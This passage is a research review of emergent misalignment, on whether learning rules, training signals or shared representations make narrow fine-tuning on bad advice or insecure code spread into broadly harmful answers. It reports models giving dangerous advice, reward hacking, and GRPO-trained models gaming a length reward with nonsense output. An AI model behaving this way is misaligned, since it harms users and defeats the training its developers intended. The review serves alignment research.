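Two learning rules can also produce the same behaviour with different internal arrangements, which then affect later learning. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31, which is like adding hours on a 31-hour clock. Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has memorised the training set. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same algorithm, in which the network represents numbers as angles on a circle and adds the angles.

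The number of neurons that carried out the algorithm differed. Sager and colleagues calculated an effective count from the size a_j of each neuron's outgoing weights:

effective neurons = (Σ a_j)² ÷ Σ a_j²

The count ranges from 1, if only one neuron has any outgoing weight, to 256, if all the neurons in the layer have equally large outgoing weights. Ordinary backpropagation with the Adam optimizer used about 154 neurons. Rescaling the gradients so that every neuron received a learning signal of the same size raised the count to 254. Accuracy on new sums was similar, at 99.8% without rescaling and 97.6% with it.

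Both of these rules use backpropagation, so the difference between 154 and 254 does not compare global with local learning. Deep feedback control is nearer to predictive coding, because a controller pushes the network's activity towards the right answer before the weights change. It used about 235 neurons, but in this version the controller's signal still travels back through the network's exact forward weights.

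The concentrated networks learned subtraction about twice as fast after addition, largely by using neurons that addition had left nearly unused. The evenly spread networks were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random. So a learning rule can affect how a network learns its next task even when its current answers look much the same. Faster transfer is different from spread, which would mean that training on addition changed the network's answers to subtraction problems before it had trained on any.

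### Three outcomes that can come apart

The bear and salmon example shows interference within a single input, where correcting one answer disturbs another. Forgetting means performing worse on tasks the network learned earlier. In emergent misalignment, a disposition spreads, so answers on many subjects shift in the same harmful direction, including answers to questions that may never have appeared in training. A learning rule that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another.

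Perfect target alignment does not limit how much training on one example affects other inputs. A network without hidden layers has a target alignment of exactly 1, so it has no interference within an example. But in the earlier calculation for such a network, which used the overlap that the effective kernel generalises, the average spread between unrelated inputs was 50% when half the units were active.

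Forgetting is closer to spread, since both concern inputs outside the current training task, but accuracy on old tasks does not show in what direction behaviour changed. A network can forget a great deal and confuse old digits at random without developing any new tendency. A language model that suggests hiring a hitman may have forgotten very little, because the advice is fluent and draws on what it learned earlier. Replaying stored examples during training can keep a network's answers to them correct, but this does not guarantee good behaviour on a question unlike any of them.

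A small-network test of the claim would need several tasks that share something like a disposition. For example, a network could learn ten tasks that each allow cautious or reckless answers, with training that rewards caution in all of them. The experimenter would then reward recklessness in one task, using backpropagation in one copy of the network and a local rule in another. Once both copies had learned the new habit equally well, the experimenter would count reckless answers in the other nine tasks. None of the experiments above has this design. The sine-wave experiment comes closest, but its tasks have no common trait.

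## Swapping the learning rule in language models

Small networks have no broad dispositions that narrow training could corrupt, so the learning rule also needs to be tested in language models. Local plasticity rules are hard to use at that scale. In *Hierarchical Zero-Order Optimization for Deep Neural Networks*, Cao, Ma and Tian (2026) note that feedback alignment and similar rules tend to accumulate errors as networks get deeper. Evolution strategies can fine-tune every weight of a large model without backpropagation, and several groups have compared them with gradient-based training.

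### Learning from a single score

One step of an evolution strategy works like this:

1. The program makes N copies of the model and adds small random noise to every weight in each copy.
2. Each copy attempts the task and receives one score.
3. The program averages the N noise patterns, weighting each by its copy's score, and moves the original weights a little in the resulting direction.

If θ is the list of weights, copy i has the weights θ + σε_i, where ε_i is its random noise and σ sets the size of the noise. The update is

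θ_new = θ + α × (1/N) × Σ_i Z_i ε_i

Here α is the step size, and Z_i is copy i's score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the copies in which a weight was increased tend to score well, the update increases that weight.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (*Evolution Strategies at Scale*, 2025) applied this method to models with up to 14 billion weights, using only 30 copies in their main tests. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a target number from a few given numbers, the method beat every version of reinforcement learning they tried on all seven models. It raised the score of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 43.8% for the best version of reinforcement learning.

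Each weight's update depends only on that weight's noise and a score shared by all weights. The method does not propagate errors backwards, and no connection's update requires the strength of another connection. In this respect it resembles REINFORCE and other accounts of synaptic learning that rely on a broadcast reward.

The resemblance is limited because evolution strategies change a weight that played no part in the task about as much as one that did, whereas the local rules described earlier leave a silent connection unchanged. Evolution strategies also don't restrict changes to the current context. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) further contrasts biological reinforcement, which it describes as strengthening a single action, with evolution, which scores whole patterns of behaviour.

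Evolution strategies also resemble gradient training more than their name suggests. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that, before the scores are standardised, the average update equals the gradient of a smoothed score. As with REINFORCE, the effects of small updates should therefore spread like those of gradient updates on average, but with 30 copies of the model, most of each update is noise.

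### What the noise does

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compares evolution strategies with GRPO for training Qwen3-4B on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension, one after another. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely.

| | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
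|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy, trained on Countdown alone | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Size of the weight change after the first task | 87 | 1.00 |
| Weights that changed by at most 0.00001 | 3.8% | 88.0% |
| Off-task drift ÷ on-task drift, over four tasks | 0.53 ± 0.41 | 0.23 ± 0.11 |

The size in the second row is the square root of the sum of all the squared weight changes. Drift is the KL divergence between the model's answers before and after training on a task. For one prompt, it is

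KL = Σ_y p_after(y) × ln[p_after(y) ÷ p_before(y)]

where p(y) is the probability of answer y. It is zero if training leaves the probabilities unchanged. The drift ratio is close to this reference's definition of spread, but the scale differs because KL grows with the square of a small change. A ratio of 0.25 means that the off-task change was roughly half as large as the on-task change.

The ratio for evolution strategies is more than twice as high, but the gap could easily be due to chance because the ± figures are standard deviations over only three runs.

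The figures for the first task are steadier. They also come from a second model, Llama-3.2-3B, though Hoy and colleagues ran that one only once. Averaging the drift on the three tasks not yet trained gives:

| Model and method | Drift on Countdown | Average drift on other tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, evolution strategies | 0.206 | 0.109 | 0.53 |
| Qwen, GRPO | 0.376 | 0.047 | 0.13 |
| Llama, evolution strategies | 0.069 | 0.110 | 1.6 |
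| Llama, GRPO | 0.072 | 0.139 | 1.9 |

In Qwen, evolution strategies spread the change about four times as far as the other method by this measure. In Llama, the other method spread it further, although both had reached almost the same Countdown accuracy. The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the method.

Drift can also help. In Qwen, evolution strategies raised chemistry accuracy from about 64% to 69% before any chemistry training, while GRPO produced no such gain. On tests of general skills over the four tasks, evolution strategies lowered general knowledge by 3.7 points but raised instruction following by 2.2, while GRPO raised general knowledge by 0.8 points but lowered instruction following by 1.3.

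Hoy and colleagues explain the large weight changes as a random walk. Most directions in which the weights can move have almost no effect on the score, so nothing pulls them either way. In those directions, each step adds random noise with a variance of α²/N per weight. After T steps in a model with d weights, the expected squared size of the total change is

α² × T × d ÷ N

With their settings (α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and about 4 billion weights), this gives a size of about 87, which matches the measurement. A random walk's distance doubles when the number of steps quadruples, and the measured size after four tasks was 173, about twice as large. In a simplified version of the problem, the useful part of the update, which lies along the gradient, makes up at most about eight billionths of the squared movement in one step.

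The wider drift in Qwen may therefore come from noisy estimates rather than from the lack of a backward pass. More copies should reduce the drift, since by the formula 3,000 copies would change the weights a tenth as much over the same number of steps.

Hoy and colleagues also moved the model's weights by increasing distances along each method's direction of change. Per unit of distance, the GRPO direction improved the trained task faster, but it also harmed general knowledge and instruction following faster than the evolution direction or a random one. Gradient updates therefore look more disruptive at equal distance, but spread has to be compared at equal learning, and GRPO needed only about a hundredth of the distance to learn the task.

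### The dispute over forgetting

Qiu and colleagues had reported little drift with evolution strategies. When they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for short answers, one setting of evolution strategies reached a reward of 0.889 with a KL divergence of 0.27 from the original model. GRPO runs with similar rewards had divergences of 0.86 to 1.59, and some produced models that earned the reward by answering in short strings of nonsense symbols. Qiu and colleagues infer that evolution strategies are less likely to remove a model's ethical guardrails, but they did not test this.

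Their measurement covers only the task being trained. The Countdown figures for Qwen agree with it, since evolution strategies drifted less than GRPO on Countdown. But they drifted more on everything else, so low drift on the trained task doesn't guarantee low drift elsewhere.

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown and tested it on a different skill, choosing the sensible ending to a short passage (HellaSwag). HellaSwag accuracy fell about 10% from its best level under evolution strategies but stayed stable under GRPO. The decline continued after about 200 steps, when Countdown accuracy had almost stopped improving. A random walk would produce this pattern, because the noise keeps moving the weights even when there is nothing left to learn. Similarly, when Hoy and colleagues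 trained for 300 steps per task instead of 100, the model forgot much more of its earlier tasks.

Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the size and density of the weight changes, but Ba and colleagues dispute this. In four models, evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, yet skills outside the training task mostly survived. Ba and colleagues could also undo most of the smaller changes with little effect on the trained task, resetting 92% to 93% of the changed weights in three of the models. They suggest that the earlier forgetting came from overfitting to a training set of 200 examples.

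That explanation seems incomplete, because GRPO used the same 200 examples and did not show the same decline. The comparison in Ba and colleagues also does not match the two methods on how much they learned. Evolution strategies changed accuracy on the grade-school mathematics used for training by +2.9, +3.9 and −0.8 points in three models, while GRPO changed it by +7.8, +7.0 and +0.5.

### Keeping backpropagation and changing the training signal

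If the learning rule determined how far training effects spread, two methods that both use backpropagation should do similar damage to other skills. One way to test this is to compare supervised fine-tuning with on-policy reinforcement learning, which trains the model on answers it has just produced.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They ran dozens of settings for each method to compare how well each preserved old skills at the same performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the old skills nearly unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning weakened them, most of all after training on mathematics.

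*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models. For both GRPO and supervised fine-tuning, it gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. The other tasks include two safety tests.

| Model and trained task | Supervised gain | Supervised drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
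| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The ratio of drop to gain ranges from 0.23 to 3.5 for supervised fine-tuning and is below 0.2 for GRPO in every row. Both methods used backpropagation to compute the updates, so backpropagation cannot explain the difference.

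Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far training moves the model from its original answers on the new task. Suppose a question has two right answers, and the model gives the first 50% of the time, the second 10% and a wrong one 40%. Reinforcement learning strengthens the right answers the model already gives. The nearest model that is always right gives them in the same ratio, 83% to 17%, and its KL divergence from the original is 0.51. Training on a dataset that always uses the second answer also makes the model always right, but with a divergence of 2.30.

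To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as correct for a picture of an even digit, so there were many ways to be right. KL divergence, measured on the digits with the two models swapped in the formula above, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The unswapped version explained 93%, while measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL explained 71%.

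They then built a set of correct labels that required the smallest possible divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage of reinforcement learning came from the answers it taught the network to give.

Chen and colleagues agree that the source of the answers matters. Removing GRPO's explicit penalty on divergence made little difference in most cases. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers, collected once before training, still caused severe forgetting, but collecting fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of it.

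They found, however, that divergence did not always predict forgetting. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) also reports mixed results. In models with 1.2 billion weights, larger divergence generally came with more forgetting, measured by prediction error, but two Qwen3 models showed no consistent link. The evidence is more direct for safety training. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models were first trained to be safe and then trained on grade-school mathematics. Their safety scores fell as divergence grew, though less in larger models.

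Divergence might explain part of emergent misalignment, since an aligned model rarely gives dangerous advice unprompted and has to change a lot to learn to do so. It cannot explain all of it, because training a model to comply with harmful requests must also move it far from its original answers, yet Betley and colleagues found no comparable misalignment in such models on ordinary questions. On-policy training does not guarantee that a model stays aligned either, since models can become misaligned through reinforcement learning on reward hacks.

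### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured emergent misalignment under a different learning rule. A limited literature search found no test of it under evolution strategies or other gradient-free methods, though one may exist.

Such a test could start from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, since Qiu and colleagues have already trained a Qwen model of this size with evolution strategies. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) includes Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in its experiments on emergent misalignment, and its data would suit the test. The data cover 12 combinations of domain and task, each with 4,100 training prompts that have both good and bad answers, so a control model can learn from the same prompts. The answers would need to be similar in length, because length heavily distorted Rao and colleagues' results.

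Every version should learn from the same fixed answers. If evolution strategies learned from rewards while backpropagation copied a dataset, the comparison would mix the learning rule with the training signal. Evolution strategies can avoid this by scoring each noisy copy on the probability it gives to the bad answers. The experimenter would then train four versions:

| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
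| Gradient updates | The usual amount of spread |
| Gradient updates, plus random noise as large as the drift under evolution strategies | Whether noise alone changes the spread |
| Evolution strategies | Whether spread needs a backward pass |
| Feedback alignment | Whether spread needs signals that use the forward weights |

The experimenter would compare the versions at the points in training where they give bad advice equally often on new prompts from the training domain. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the trained task. The experimenter would therefore need to confirm in a pilot run that gradient updates make the chosen model misaligned, and to test every version throughout training.

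The tests should cover several kinds of misconduct outside the training domain, as in the benchmark from Domingues and colleagues. Coherence checks matter especially for evolution strategies, because their noise could damage the model. Three runs per method would be too few. If misalignment varied between runs as much as the drift ratios did in Hoy and colleagues' study, an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the same size at the usual 5% significance threshold would require about 15 runs per method.

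If gradient updates and evolution strategies produced equal misalignment, that would show that the effect does not need a backward pass. Following a gradient could still be the cause, because evolution strategies approximate one too. If evolution strategies produced less misalignment, the version with added noise would show whether noise was responsible. Feedback alignment departs further from the gradient, so it would test the original claim more directly, but a model trained with it might never learn the bad advice well enough for a fair comparison.

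## Testing whether shared representations cause the spread

Until someone runs that experiment, researchers can test the main rival explanation, that shared representations cause the spread. They can keep the learning rule fixed and check whether a model's activity before training predicts where the harm will appear. They can also change that activity directly, or put the bad examples in the prompt so that no weights change.

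### Predicting the harm before training

The correlation of −0.73 that Li and colleagues found between distance and harm comes from a test of prediction. They ran each original model on the prompts in the harmful dataset and recorded the activity in a middle layer at the last token of each prompt. The average of these patterns, m, stands for the whole dataset. If h is the activity for a test prompt,

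distance = 1 − (h · m) ÷ (|h| × |m|)

which is zero when the two patterns point in the same direction. They then fine-tuned the model and had another language model score its answers to 822 prompts from chatbot users, from 0 (harmless) to 100. The original models' scores had almost no correlation with distance (−0.07), so the trend came from the training.

Individual answers are probably much less predictable than the correlation of −0.73 suggests. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, put them in groups of up to 20 and averaged the harm scores in each group, which hides most of the variation that distance doesn't explain. If they computed the correlation from those group averages and the relation is linear, a correlation of only about −0.22 across individual prompts would be enough to produce their average Pearson correlation of −0.72. Distance would then account for about 5%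 of the variation in harm between individual prompts.

Some of the trend may also reflect how much room a prompt leaves for a harmful answer. Prompts closer to the three bad-advice datasets were more open-ended, and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* found that prompts with more room for a coherent harmful answer got more such answers after fine-tuning. For example, a request to translate a sentence is unlike a request for medical advice, but it is also harder to answer harmfully. Open-endedness can't be the whole explanation, because distance from the insecure-code data was not strongly linked to it and still predicted harm.

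Distance hardly predicts how small changes in wording affect harm scores. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, which left their meaning largely unchanged. The harm scores for the same question then varied by an average of 51 to 74 points, depending on the model. In the three models for which they report the comparison, the correlation between distance and these differences was between −0.06 and −0.12. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's harm scores did better, at 0.53 to 0.75, but it can't be used to predict the scores before training because fitting it requires the fine-tuned model.

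The effective kernel gives a reason to expect such failures, because it depends on gradient signals and activity overlap in every layer, while this distance measures only activity overlap in one layer.

### Adding and removing features

A correlation can't show that shared activity causes the harm. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does by changing GPT-4o's activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a set of 2.1 million. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activity.

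They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then added each feature's direction to the original model to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted it from the fine-tuned models to see whether the misalignment went away. They also looked at the documents that activated a feature most to find out what it represented.

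The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding it raised the original model's overall misalignment score from 0 to 57%, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Many of the other strong features involved sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

No single feature reproduced the behaviour of a fine-tuned model. With the toxic persona feature added, GPT-4o scored 54% on a test for illegal recommendations but 0% on a test for factual errors. Models fine-tuned on bad advice about mathematics, science, health or cars scored between 61% and 92% on the factual-error test.

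Fine-tuning also weakens some features. The strongest example in OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* is a feature that responds to plain explanatory writing. Restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Subtracting these protective features from the original model often had little effect, so losing them doesn't seem to be enough to cause misalignment.

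That asymmetry bears on another explanation of the effect. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes that fine-tuning removes a model's inhibitions and moves it back towards a raw text predictor. The weakened assistant features fit this explanation, but Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been through safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Since it had fewer inhibitions to lose, their loss is probably not the main cause.

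Their repair experiment suggests that the broad misconduct and the narrow habit of writing insecure code are partly separate. Training on insecure code had raised one model's misalignment score to 17.7%. After 35 small updates on correct health advice, the score fell to 0.5%, compared with 0.1% after the same number of updates on secure code. The model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Differences in answer length may have contributed to the repair, as they did in Rao and colleagues' experiments, but it isn't obvious why length alone would leave the coding habit in place.

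### Bad examples without weight updates

A language model can also learn a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Afonin and colleagues reported that narrow examples in a prompt can produce broadly misaligned answers, but Betley and colleagues did not find this effect with in-context examples. The number of examples, their subject or the choice of model could explain the disagreement, so it isn't clear how dependable the effect is.

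If a narrow lesson given in a prompt does spread, then spread doesn't require a gradient update, because the weights don't change during the lesson. The steering vectors described earlier also suggest this. But the models given these prompts were trained with backpropagation, so neither result shows that a model trained by another rule would respond the same way.

Li and colleagues instead used prompts containing eight harmful answers to the eight standard questions. Because these examples were already broad, the experiment tested whether the harm carries over to new questions, not whether a narrow lesson spreads. They compared these prompts with an instruction to be evil and with fine-tuning on insecure code, averaging the results over four models.

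| Method | Average harm score | Correlation of harm with distance from the insecure-code data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Instruction to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight harmful examples in the prompt | 17.5 | +0.43 |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not simply give a model a general evil persona, since the harm from a prompted persona doesn't, on average, fall with distance from the training data. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the prompted models never saw the insecure code, so their behaviour has little reason to depend on distance from it. In the Olmo model, harm did fall with distance, and the correlation was almost the same with the evil instruction (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). All of these figures are compatible with fine-tuning strengthening a persona that some prompts activate more than others.

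### Why training finds the broad solution

Shared representations make broad misalignment possible, but they don't explain why a model fails to learn the narrow lesson by itself. Anna Soligo and Ed Turner, in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, investigated this by training models to give bad medical advice and behave normally elsewhere. They added a penalty to the usual error:

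total loss = error on the bad medical advice + β × KL divergence on other subjects

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty worked for a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter, so a narrow solution exists even when training can adjust very little, and gradient updates can reach it.

Soligo and Turner compared these narrow solutions with the broad ones that training finds without the penalty. The broad solutions had a lower error on the medical data itself, even after accounting for the size of the change to the model. The performance of the broad solutions was also less sensitive to small shifts in the direction of the change. When they removed the penalty and continued training from a narrow solution, the model moved to the broad one.

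A network with two units and one output illustrates the advantage in size. Suppose unit A has activity 3 on every subject, and unit B has activity 1 on medical questions and 0 on everything else. Training must raise the output on medical questions by 10.

| Solution | Change in A's weight | Change in B's weight | Size of the change | Spread to other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
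| Gradient updates | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.9 |

Gradient updates change each weight in proportion to its unit's activity, so most of the change occurs in the weights of the unit that every subject uses. The narrow solution needs a change about three times as large as the broad one. The delta rule, which is local, makes the same changes as gradient updates. So learning can favor the broad solution without backpropagation if the shared signal is strong and the rule changes weights in proportion to activity.

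This toy can't explain why a model would abandon a narrow solution it had already reached, because both solutions fit the medical data perfectly. *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* takes up one suggestion. A narrowly misaligned model has to recognise whether a question is medical, and the usual training error is severe when it gets this wrong. Suppose it gives the wanted bad answer a probability of 0.9 on 99% of medical questions but fails to recognise the other 1%, where the probability is 0.001. With the error equal to −ln p, its average error is

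0.99 × 0.105 + 0.01 × 6.91 = 0.173

A model that is always misaligned, and gives the bad answer a probability of only 0.85 each time, has an average error of 0.163. This is lower than the other model's average error, even though the always-misaligned model does slightly worse on almost every question. In the flamingo project, clearer cues that a question belonged to the narrow domain reduced the broad misalignment, while the models stayed misaligned within the domain. That fits the suggestion, though a clear cue could also help just by acting as a context gate.

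Any learning rule that follows the gradient on average should show the same tendency to favour the broad solution, because whether that solution has the lower error depends on the model and the data, not on the learning rule. Evolution strategies might even strengthen this tendency, because they score noisy copies of the model and so favour solutions that tolerate noise, as the broad one seems to.

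A rule that limits how many connections it changes, rather than the total size of the change, could behave differently. In the toy network, changing A's weight alone or B's weight alone would count as one connection, so the limit wouldn't favour either, even though A's weight would need a change of only 3.3 and B's would need 10. Soligo and Turner's results give no basis for predicting the effects of rules that don't reduce the error at all, such as plain Hebbian learning.

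### What the fine-tuned models share

Researchers disagree about what the broad solution consists of. An earlier paper by Soligo and colleagues, *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* (2025), argued for a common misalignment direction. According to Li and colleagues, the method obtains a vector by subtracting a model's average activity on one kind of answer from its average on another. Models trained on different datasets gave similar vectors, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Adding the vector induced misalignment, and removing it reduced misalignment.

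Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with datasets in different formats, and much of the similarity disappeared.

| Model | Training data compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
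| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The Qwen figures fit poorly with the idea of a misalignment direction. Bad medical advice had more in common with a harmless liking for out-of-tune recorder solos than with the same medical advice written as code. The average drop of 52.5% in misalignment when the data was written as code also suggests that format matters a great deal.

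Removing the wrong direction can increase misalignment. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%.

However, two models may still share representations when their directions have low similarity. Haseeb and Tahir, whose study comes next, warn that a difference between average activities may also capture the content or style of the answers. If a code-trained model's bad answers contain more code than its good ones, its direction will partly represent code. Nadaf's directions avoid some of this problem because the response stayed the same and only the description of the speaker changed. Those directions partly overlap across domains, including code, which supports a shared persona.

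Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked instead for shared attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. For each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how far each one moved the original model's activity towards that copy's misalignment direction.

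Three heads appeared in the top five of all three copies. If every head were equally likely to rank in the top five, the chance of even one head appearing in all three lists would be about one in a thousand. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads in the same layers |
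|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads were also partly interchangeable. Giving one copy the output of another copy's three shared heads restored 59% to 119% of the effect that its own heads had on its preference for harmful answers. The generation and exchange tests used only nine prompts, and all three datasets consist of advice, the format in which Li and colleagues found high similarity. So the study gives good evidence of shared machinery within one format, but it can't show whether a model trained on insecure code would use the same heads.

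"Format" may be too narrow a word for what Li and colleagues changed. Writing a function is a different task from advising someone, so their reformatting changed the task as well as the appearance of the data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) and fine-tuned a separate model on each of the 12 combinations. Misalignment spread more readily to a new subject than to a new task. Advice and tutoring affected each other strongly, perhaps because both tell the user what to do.

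All chat prompts also share a template, with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. According to the piggyback hypothesis, narrow training ties the bad behaviour to these markers, so it spreads to every later conversation that contains them. In the terms used for low-rank adapters, the change would respond to activity that is present in every prompt, whatever the subject.

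Several findings make this plausible. OpenAI's assistant feature is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. In base models trained on insecure code, a template that labels the speaker as an assistant leads to much more misalignment than one that labels it as a second user. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) studies a related effect, where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The effect often disappeared when the test context differed from the training context, but sometimes the default template markers were enough to trigger it.

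The markers could explain why training on one subject affects distant ones, but not what the model learns, because training on secure code or good medical advice uses the same template and doesn't cause broad misalignment. A direct test would be to penalize changes in how the model processes the markers during training (token-regularized training). If the hypothesis is right, misalignment should then spread less, even when the model gives as much bad advice within the training domain as it would without the penalty.

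Rao and colleagues are more sceptical. They found only limited evidence of stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment, and suggest that some of the behaviour reflects the datasets and scoring methods. The interventions on features and heads are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this view, because random heads had much less effect than the selected ones. But the results from Olmo and Qwen suggest that a signature found with one kind of data may not hold for another.

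### Whether pretraining supplies the shared structure

A persona feature that responds to fictional villains presumably comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice in one domain, and it became misaligned on other subjects. A reward is a single number for each answer and contains no description of a malicious character, so the model probably used a representation of one that it already had. The misaligned model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

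*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* reports a more controlled test, using a small model trained from scratch on invented sequences. Each task had two acceptable kinds of answer. The researchers trained the model to give the first kind everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give the second kind in one combination of subject and task. The second kind spread to other combinations, especially those with similar tasks. The change spread more widely from tasks the model had learned well, although that comparison included only six tasks. For a difficult task, including more answers of the second kind in pretraining widened the spread.

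Neither kind of answer was harmful, and the data contained no characters, so this spread can't depend on a persona learned from human writing. Rewarding the first kind of answer in every task may have been enough to link the tasks inside the model. Bordelon and Pehlevan's linear network formed a similar link between unrelated inputs with the same target.

Stories about dangerous AI are one possible source of the shared structure in real language models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly, and found that discussion of AI contributes to misalignment. This shows that pretraining text can affect a model's general conduct, but not that such text is necessary for a narrow lesson to spread.

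A model trained without any text about modern AI could test that. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained only on text from before 1931. If training Talkie on bad medical advice made it broadly misaligned, modern writing about AI could not be necessary for the spread. A limited search found no first-hand report of that experiment. Its result would need careful interpretation, because old books contain many villains, and any chat training based on a modern model's answers could introduce modern ideas about AI. The experiment also would not separate the effect of the text from that of the learning rule. That would require pretraining a second model on the same text without backpropagation.

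## Confining what a language model learns to one context

Soligo and Turner trained a model to give bad medical advice and confined the effect to medicine by penalising changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects. Context gating is a less direct method. The experimenter adds a signal during training that marks the situation in which the lesson applies, but doesn't change the learning rule. If a model trained by backpropagation then applies the lesson only in that situation, global gradients do not necessarily spread the effects of narrow training.

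### An instruction that accounts for the behaviour

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that requests or describes the unwanted behaviour. The instruction is absent when people use the finished model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) first tested the method on harmless habits. GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on answers to mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it then showed both habits in unrelated conversations. When every training prompt also told the model to speak Spanish, it later answered in English, but often still in capitals. When the prompts told it to use capitals instead, it later stopped using them but often still answered in Spanish.

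Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the answers less surprising to the model, so training changes the model less. Under the usual training error, −ln p, the push towards the target choice is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that choice. For example, if the instruction raises the original model's probability of starting an answer in Spanish from 0.01 to 0.9, the push towards Spanish falls from 0.99 to 0.1. The instruction doesn't make the capitals any less surprising, so the model still learns them.

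This explanation predicts that only a relevant instruction will work. Tan and colleagues found that instructions mentioning malice or faulty code reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, while a similarly worded instruction that mentioned only writing code did not. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same short title, measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training. In four of five cases, instructions that brought it out more strongly tended to inoculate better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90.

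The fifth case doesn't fit this explanation, because none of the instructions made the original Qwen-2-7B base model cheat on programming problems, yet training with them still reduced the cheating it learned. Reduced surprise may therefore be only part of the mechanism. The instruction also changes the model's activity, so an update made with the instruction present may have less effect without it.

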